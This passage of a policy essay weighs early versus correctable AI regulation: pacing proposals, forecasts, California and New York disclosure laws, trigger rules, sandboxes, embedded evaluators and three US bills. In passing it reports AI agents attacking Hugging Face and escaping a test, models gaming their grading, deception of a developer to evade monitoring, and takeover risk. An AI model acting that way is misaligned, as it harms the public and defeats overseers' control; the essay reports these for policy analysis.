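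Amodei said he was convinced because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt in that attack, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that every leading developer let in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

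In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. But he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

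The AI Futures Project wants to go further. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues described four options, which they called tentative:

- The government could order a temporary pause in making models more capable.
- Companies could have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for building better models.
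- Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to automate their research.
- Independent assessors could hold each company to a maximum risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The figure is only an example, but a company that stayed exactly at the limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%.

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down now, "with essentially no further preparation", although preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective. Employees of the companies are less sure. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to support international work on the necessary tools because "today, the world lacks" them. Part of the difference is scope, since a government can give orders to companies on its own territory more easily than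 it can slow down the whole world. Lifland and colleagues also answer the objection that China would race ahead, arguing that a US slowdown would slow Chinese companies too because they learn from American models and could steal American methods.

Some pessimists think very little time is left. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that models rewarded for high scores in training are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. The EU took about three years to turn the first draft of the AI Act into law, so if Christiano is right, a legislature that starts today and works at that speed could finish too late.

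### How much time would a slowdown buy?

A slowdown helps with the pacing problem only if it lasts long enough for someone to make a law. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimated that Amodei's waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He assumed that the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period. If it kept to 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

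The two-month waiting period might give engineers time to test a model, but it would be too short for a parliament to respond to one. Even the EU's amendment to the AI Act, which was quick, took eight months.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a more drastic plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would publish how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and no company could use more than 15% of it to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% for this before the cap. They roughly estimate that the cap would gain a year, which is enough for an amendment but not for a law that takes two years. They consider a year "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", and would use it to set up something more durable.

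Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If China refused, he would let development resume as slowly as the United States could manage without falling behind. Amodei says much less about an international agreement, and expects that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

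All these delays come from the AI Futures Project's own forecasts of how fast AI will speed up AI research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that there will be any such takeoff. If he is right, these policies would gain less time, but legislators would also need less.

Governments could also pay for safety without delaying any model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan found that moving computing power from customers to safety research could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario.

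### People who cross the lines

Several pessimists fear bad early rules as much as optimists do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei criticised people who in 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", and said that a backlash had been inevitable. Leicht regards a complete pause as a blunder because companies might have to resume from a worse position. He supports working out the details of pacing now so that policymakers don't adopt "a flawed version" in a crisis. One signatory of the employees' statement also warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

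Lifland and colleagues order their options partly with this fear in mind. They consider a limit on monthly risk the best rule in theory, but it depends on subjective judgements, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it. They would start with simpler rules about computing power.

Some people who want to restrain regulators also want early disclosure. Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act to give the country one set of rules for developers, but those rules include audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting a framework that "keeps pace without undermining American innovation". Frazier asks for pilot programmes and for laws that expire or that legislators must review. He hopes for politicians who can admit that a policy failed and change it.

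Narayanan has moved furthest. In an online note about Anthropic's data on automation, he doubted that an intelligence explosion was close, but he thought people could lose control if AI systems built their successors without human involvement. He called that closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than thresholds of computing power or harm. Amodei's waiting period targets the same loop. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses why a middle ground with the AI Futures Project's scenario is hard to find. The two sides' overall forecasts are still far apart, but they can support the same rule without agreeing on a forecast.

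Calling AI a "normal" technology can also support more regulation, because governments regulate most normal technologies heavily. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market, and in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, compared them to the railways that once carried 90% of America's coal. States and Congress regulated the railways' prices, and Ali would require the cloud companies to treat all customers alike.

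### The premises that decide the matter

Most of the disagreement comes down to five premises.

| Premise | Optimists | Pessimists | Evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of diffusion | Organisations change slowly, so harm appears while it is still small | AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for anyone else | Use and revenue have grown quickly, but GDP and total employment have hardly changed |
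| Reversibility | Companies can withdraw products, and courts can compensate victims | Nobody can recall a published model or undo a loss of control | Governments have changed hosted products, but nobody has a way to recall published weights |
| Warnings | Small accidents will come before large ones | The first large accident may be the last, and companies may conceal the small ones | The attack on Hugging Face was a warning, but Australia learned of the Medicare breach months late |
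| The costlier mistake | A bad rule blocks benefits that nobody sees, and it may last for decades | A missing rule may allow a disaster that nobody can repair | Legislators have replaced some early AI rules, and there is no record of an AI catastrophe to learn from |
| Regulators' competence | Too low to regulate well in advance | Too low to catch up unless the technology slows down | The EU amended the AI Act in eight months, but took years to start on nudification apps |

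Optimists and pessimists often have different settings in mind when they discuss AI's diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor mean hospitals, schools and offices, where change may well take decades. Amodei fears what happens inside a few companies, where programmers adopted AI almost at once. Both could be right, so slow diffusion is a good reason to postpone rules about AI in most workplaces, but not rules about automated AI research.

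Low competence among regulators doesn't clearly favour either camp. Optimists infer that regulators should leave AI to the courts, the market and general laws, but these also depend on capable officials, as does a programme of resilience. Pessimists infer that regulators need simple rules and more time. Lifland, for instance, sees "many huge problems" with letting the government block dangerous models, but he would still allow it because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

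A decision about the most capable models therefore depends mostly on whether serious mistakes are reversible and whether small accidents usually come before them. If both are true, legislators can wait for the small accidents even if AI advances very quickly, but if neither is true, waiting is dangerous even if AI advances slowly.

### Arguments that prove too much

An argument for waiting is suspect if its supporters would want to wait at every stage. When a technology is new, they can say nobody knows its effects. A few years later, they can say the industry is still fragile, or that foreign competitors will overtake it. Once everybody uses the technology, they can say a rule would be too disruptive. Someone who accepts each of these reasons in turn opposes regulation, even if they say they object only to its timing.

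The learning period for private spaceflight is a warning that a temporary delay in regulation can last much longer than planned. Congress meant the period to last eight years, but has extended it repeatedly, most recently to 2028. The extensions may be reasonable, since few people fly and they accept the danger in writing. A 24-year learning period for AI would be much harder to defend, because people harmed by someone else's use of AI haven't agreed to the risk.

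The idea that societies muddle through has a related weakness, because it equates survival with success. The United States muddled through leaded petrol, but the lead lowered the intelligence of a great many children. Past survival is also weak evidence about a harm that would leave nobody able to adapt.

Optimists can avoid this objection by saying in advance what would end the wait. Narayanan, for example, names recursive self-improvement. The moratorium proposed in 2025 had no such condition and would have lasted ten years regardless of how AI developed.

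Pessimists have the opposite problem, because their argument could justify halting almost any new technology. Every new technology has unknown effects, and it is easy to imagine almost any of them causing an irreversible disaster. If that were enough to justify a halt, governments would have had to stop particle colliders and recombinant DNA research indefinitely. The open letter of 2023 asked for a pause of only six months, but a government that had blocked models more powerful than GPT-4 until it felt confident would probably still be blocking them. Developers have since released many such models, including some that anyone can download, and none has caused a catastrophe.

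Pessimists can answer by pointing out how the most capable AI differs from other technologies. Its developers use it to build its successors, agents have already escaped from a test, and copies of a published model can't be recalled. None of this applies to a program that screens job applications, so the argument doesn't justify stopping every use of AI.

Amodei does fairly well on this test, since he rejected a pause in 2023, supported a slowdown in 2026 and said what had changed. But his company's competitive position had also changed. The media scholar Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he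 objected to letting the industry police itself. His objection is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

### What the forecasts got wrong

Past forecasts can help check some of these premises. Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI forecasts for years, scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders overestimated it slightly.

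Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

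The belief that AI progress is mostly hype has therefore held up badly, and so has any plan to delay regulation for a long time based on that belief. If a legislator in 2025 had asked typical experts when AI would gain certain abilities, and had scheduled laws for those years, some of the laws would have come several years late. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less affected because it depends on how fast organisations change.

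The evidence on diffusion is mixed. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. But people adopted AI faster than expected. Forecasters typically expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which members of the AI Futures Project imagined very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Either the economic effects lag behind adoption, as they did with electric motors, or much of this use doesn't achieve much.

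The pessimists' forecasts of capability have done well. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. This is a reason to take its authors seriously on when AI will gain new abilities. It is much weaker evidence for their 75% risk of catastrophe, since someone can correctly predict how fast AI will advance and still be wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

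Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. If that holds for Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents, his six to twelve months from September 2026 becomes six months to three years, or some time between March 2027 and September 2029. This rule of thumb concerns what AI can do, so it can't show whether agents would attack anything. But a legislature that wanted defences in place by March 2027 would have had less time after Amodei's warning than the EU took to amend a law it had already passed.

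## Can a rule be both early and correctable?

A rule can be both early and correctable if it mainly collects information, or if someone other than the regulated companies can tell when it needs changing and has the power to change it. Most designs that governments and companies have tried for AI meet only part of the second condition. Even if a rule is correctable, it may at first be too weak to stop an irreversible harm, which legislators can't undo by amending the rule afterwards.

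In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between making a misguided rule early and waiting dangerously long, because it assumes that legislators get only one attempt. They want agencies to gather evidence and adjust a rule throughout its life, and to examine and improve how they learn. But they name no regulator that works this way, and they concede that political agreement is often so hard to reach that nobody wants to reopen it.

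*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. Officials would review and update rules as evidence arrives, because they start with little information and the technology keeps changing. If a technology could cause an extreme loss, the paper advises regulators to specify that loss in advance and use scenarios to plan for it. It also warns that people may evade a rule or campaign against it, so regulators should prepare to cope with some of the harm as well as prevent it. Nudification sites that switch from one free model to another are an example of such evasion.

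### Disclosure laws

Legislators can require companies to disclose information before anyone knows what the danger is, so disclosure laws suit the information problem well. They do less about the power problem, because a company that reports a risk can usually keep selling the product.

California chose disclosure after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action" (quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

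California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the company writes most of the rule, the rule is easy to correct but can also be weak.

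New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no results yet. California's emergency office doesn't have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

The most useful evidence so far concerns the definition of an incident. The New York and California laws share a weakness, which is that most kinds of critical incident require actual harm. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can count without any injury, but in California only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Leaded petrol would not have qualified as a catastrophe, because it did a little harm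 to each of millions of people over decades.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the June 2026 federal draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. The draft did not require actual harm or a single incident, but it left out deception. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks. If legislatures also copy one another's definitions, they will reproduce the gaps in them.

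California began correcting its definition after the attack on Hugging Face, about seven months after the law took effect. But officials learned of the problem from an incident that the law probably did not cover.

Some people propose requiring disclosure in exchange for delaying other regulation. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, drafted a federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that combined transparency duties for developers with a three-year national "learning period" meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Ball's learning period was shorter than the House moratorium of 2025 and more likely to give legislators useful information.

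### Duties that wait for a trigger

A trigger rule imposes duties only when a stated condition is met, such as an AI system showing a certain capability in tests. Legislators do the slow work of passing the rule in advance, which helps with the pacing problem. But they still have to guess which condition will signal danger, so the information problem remains.

Since 1970, a trigger rule in the United States has made workers eligible for extra weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment in their state passes a set level. Officials with no stake in the result publish the figure, so companies and workers have little to dispute. But the original measure counted only people claiming benefits, and over time a smaller share of the unemployed claimed them. In the recession of the early 1990s, few states reached the trigger, although many people were out of work. Congress had to pass a temporary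 programme, and it also let states adopt a different measure.

A trigger also has to allow for the time companies need to comply. If legislators want safeguards in place when AI reaches a capability level *T*, compliance takes *L* months and capability doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be

*T* × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

Suppose legislators want safeguards in place by the time AI can complete 1,000-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, and companies need six months to introduce them. The duties should then start when METR's time horizon reaches about 315 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 550 hours if it doubles every seven months. An estimate of the horizon that is wrong by a factor of two would shift the start by one doubling time. On the faster trend that is 3.6 months, more than half of the six months companies need.

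Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Including expectations gives a company more time to prepare, but outsiders can hardly check them. An observed speed-up would not have been much clearer, because if a law had imposed duties at a twofold speed-up, the company could have cited the wide range around METR's estimate to argue that the duties did not yet apply.

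Anthropic itself decided that it had met the threshold, and its own policy determines what follows. It deserves some credit for acting on an expectation, but a company facing expensive legal duties would have a reason to predict slow progress. Legislators could instead let an agency decide whether the trigger has been met, or presume that it has unless the developer can show otherwise.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using 10^25 operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. A rule triggered by what developers expect works better for computing power than for AI-accelerated research, because developers can't plan when AI will start to speed up their work.

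### Reviews and expiry dates

A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force if they don't. A sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless legislators renew it. Both let legislators act before they know everything and are meant to make the rule less likely to become entrenched.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. By contrast, the federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. In both cases, nobody had to show whether the law had worked before Congress extended it or let it expire.

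Compulsory reviews often change little. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of their rules between 2001 and 2006. In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), it reported that voluntary reviews led to action more often than compulsory ones, most of which changed nothing. Some rules under compulsory review may have needed no change, and agencies probably chose to review the rules they already wanted to fix.

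In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) checked whether eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 include provisions for adapting them. He used 14 criteria, including whether officials must collect data, whether the law names indicators that should guide a revision, and who can propose one. Nearly all the laws schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. Only the AI Act and a law on computer chips define indicators in any detail. Under all eight laws, only the European Commission can formally start a revision.

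The AI Act did comparatively well. The Commission must review the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and most other parts every four years. A board of national representatives can recommend changes. But Schrepel counted provisions in the laws and did not measure whether they improved anything.

The nudification ban is a small test of those provisions. The Commission had to consider each year whether the list of bans needed changing, but this ban came from Parliament. Parliament could add it only because the Commission had already reopened the Act for other reasons. The Grok scandal seems to have mattered more than the review clause.

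The Montreal Protocol shows how a review can work. From 1990 the parties had to reassess their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. A two-thirds vote to cut a listed chemical faster could bind all of them without a new treaty. Governments could start in 1987 with a modest cut and tighten it as the evidence improved. They had advantages that AI regulators lack, since scientists could measure the chemicals in the air and manufacturers could make money from substitutes.

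### Soft law

Organizations can adopt a code of conduct or a technical standard without waiting for a legislature. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) presented such soft law as the "new normal", particularly for information technology, because constitutional protection of speech limits what American regulators can do.

Marchant defended soft law on practical grounds in an article for the Carnegie Council, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He recalled that some people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only formal law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it in 2021. Soft law is also easier to try out and abandon, and it can apply across borders.

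Before ChatGPT was released, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they did what they promised. Roughly 210 did have one, but a mechanism can exist without being used, so the share of programmes that are enforced may be much lower.

Soft law works best when someone controls access to something people need. Stem cell researchers follow agreed standards because leading journals won't publish their work otherwise. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, and a court may treat the code as evidence of what a careful company would do. Marchant acknowledged that companies have less reason to follow guidelines that reduce their profits, such as one against manipulating users.

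In the second round of the survey by Ojanen and colleagues, 80% of the European specialists disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, assessments and codes of practice. One complained that AI companies in Britain had promised early access for testing and then not provided it. A voluntary code is easy to correct, but the companies it is supposed to restrain can also drop it.

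### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a company can develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that sandboxes and similar measures allow the AI Act to address the Collingridge dilemma by "acting early enough to prevent harm, yet flexibly enough to sustain innovation".

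The Act, as it then stood, required every EU country to have a sandbox by August 2026. The regulator can suspend or end a test that reveals a serious risk, and a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith doesn't face fines under the Act. Outside the sandboxes, makers of some high-risk systems can run tests in real conditions if participants give informed consent and can withdraw.

These trials address both halves of the dilemma, because regulators learn about a product while few people depend on it. They resemble the limited experiments that Gans recommended. But Eguiluz and colleagues report no results from AI sandboxes. They mention that Spain has opened one and that 57 countries operate 73 sandboxes for financial technology.

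Financial sandboxes have a longer record. Cornelli and colleagues, in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), found that companies entering Britain's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than comparable companies that had not yet entered. That suggests investors valued the supervision, but it doesn't show whether customers were safer or the regulator wrote better rules.

The paper's historical examples don't settle the question of timing either. Thalidomide, a drug given to pregnant women, caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, and the United States then required stricter trials for new drugs. In aviation, the chance of a fatal accident on a North American departure was one in 25,000 in 1959, and it is now about one in 29 million in the United States or the EU. Regulators learned much of what they know about aircraft from crashes, and engineers also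 improved the aircraft. These examples are good evidence that an industry can prosper under strict rules, but legislators wrote many of those rules after people had died.

Sandboxes are also a poor fit for the most capable AI. The AI Act gives small companies priority, but a few large developers make the leading models, and they can release them without entering a sandbox. When Ojanen and colleagues asked 18 specialists what would keep the Act up to date, sandboxes came last of six options, with 61 of a possible 90 points. Enough money and staff for enforcement came first, with 80.

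### Assessors inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

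An assessor inside a company can find a problem before the company releases a model, when it is still easy to fix. METR's earlier investigation at Anthropic produced an estimate that nobody outside could have made, although the company redacted much of the evidence.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside large banks. American bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, but they report to government agencies that can order a bank to change. METR can publish its findings but can't order Anthropic to do anything, and when the company redacts a report, government officials may not see the full version.

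Legal powers aren't enough if officials are slow to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. They knew about the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time.

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, but this may change. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for a law requiring independent monitors at every company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced AI until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

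Legislators would have to choose between private and government assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 combine several of these designs. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill, MONITOR is Schiff's, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. The table applies Collingridge's idea of corrigibility to them, and its last column is a rough judgement.

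| Bill | How early it would act | How easily people could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Private verifiers would evaluate models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Fairly easily, since it prescribes the least, but weak verifiers could hide its mistakes |
| MONITOR | Developers would need approval before releasing a model | Less easily, since nobody would see what a wrongly refused model could have done |
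| SAFE AI | Government evaluators would test models before the company itself used them, but most duties would start after 18 months | Fairly easily if the regulator is competent, since it could revise its own standards |

The SAFE AI Act covers a danger that MONITOR's approval requirement could miss. If a company uses a model to automate its own research, the model may be dangerous long before its release, and a release licence would come too late. The Act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research. Representative Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Letting an agency set these limits does make them easier to revise than numbers in a statute.

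Hashim and colleagues point out that its long preparation time is a serious weakness. Most of the duties would begin only after eighteen months. At METR's recent rate, that is five doublings, so AI could by then complete tasks 32 times as long. At one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be about six times as long. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but until the evaluators were in place, the Secretary would depend largely on companies to learn of an emergency.

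A regulator could also have the powers it needs but too few staff to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a similar proposal, concluded that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If CAISI fell behind, it would have to delay safe models or approve some models without testing them properly.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verifiers instead. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supported the July version of FRONTIER, as saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants verifiers to compete and to answer for what happens in the real world. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers choose and pay their verifiers, it could also reward lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks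 paid them to rate the investments the banks were selling.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. If Congress made the federal rule too weak, states could pass stronger laws and show whether those worked better. But states couldn't correct a federal rule that was too strict.

Drafting has been fast. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. Passage has been much slower. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when new members take their seats, will have to start again.

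### Objections to rules that change

Companies object that they can't plan around a rule that may change. Schrepel takes this seriously, because officials who could change a rule at will might enforce it arbitrarily. He wants the law to specify how rules are adapted. A company can plan for a review if it knows the date, the evidence officials will consider and the limits on what they may change. An adaptive speed limit gives companies similar notice, since it changes only with the evidence.

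Fixed rules haven't given AI companies much certainty either, as the late changes to the EU's and Colorado's laws show. Planned revisions would probably have been less disruptive than those late changes. Small companies would still find it harder than large ones to keep up with frequent revisions.

Lobbying is a harder problem. Each review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule, so annual reviews of the AI Act's lists would give them ten chances in ten years. Companies can afford to attend every review, while an applicant whom a hiring program rejected unfairly will probably never hear about one. Legislators could hold fewer reviews and have independent experts publish the evidence first, as the Montreal Protocol's parties do. But they can't exclude companies entirely, because companies hold much of the information a review needs.

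Critics also worry that adaptive rules will loosen more easily than they tighten. The recent record partly supports them. Colorado dropped its central duties, and the EU delayed some duties and softened another. But the EU also added the nudification ban, and California is reconsidering its definition of an incident. Both of these moves towards tighter rules followed a publicised incident, whereas companies' complaints about cost were enough to loosen a rule. If a harm stayed hidden, as lead poisoning did for decades, the only pressure would be to loosen the rule.

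Legislators can offset this by choosing what happens to a rule if nobody acts. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is irreversible, so a restriction on publication could stay in force until officials find good evidence for relaxing it. A paperwork requirement for hiring programs could expire after a few years unless legislators see evidence that it has helped applicants. One statute can contain both clauses, but legislators would have to decide which harms are irreversible while they still know relatively little about them.
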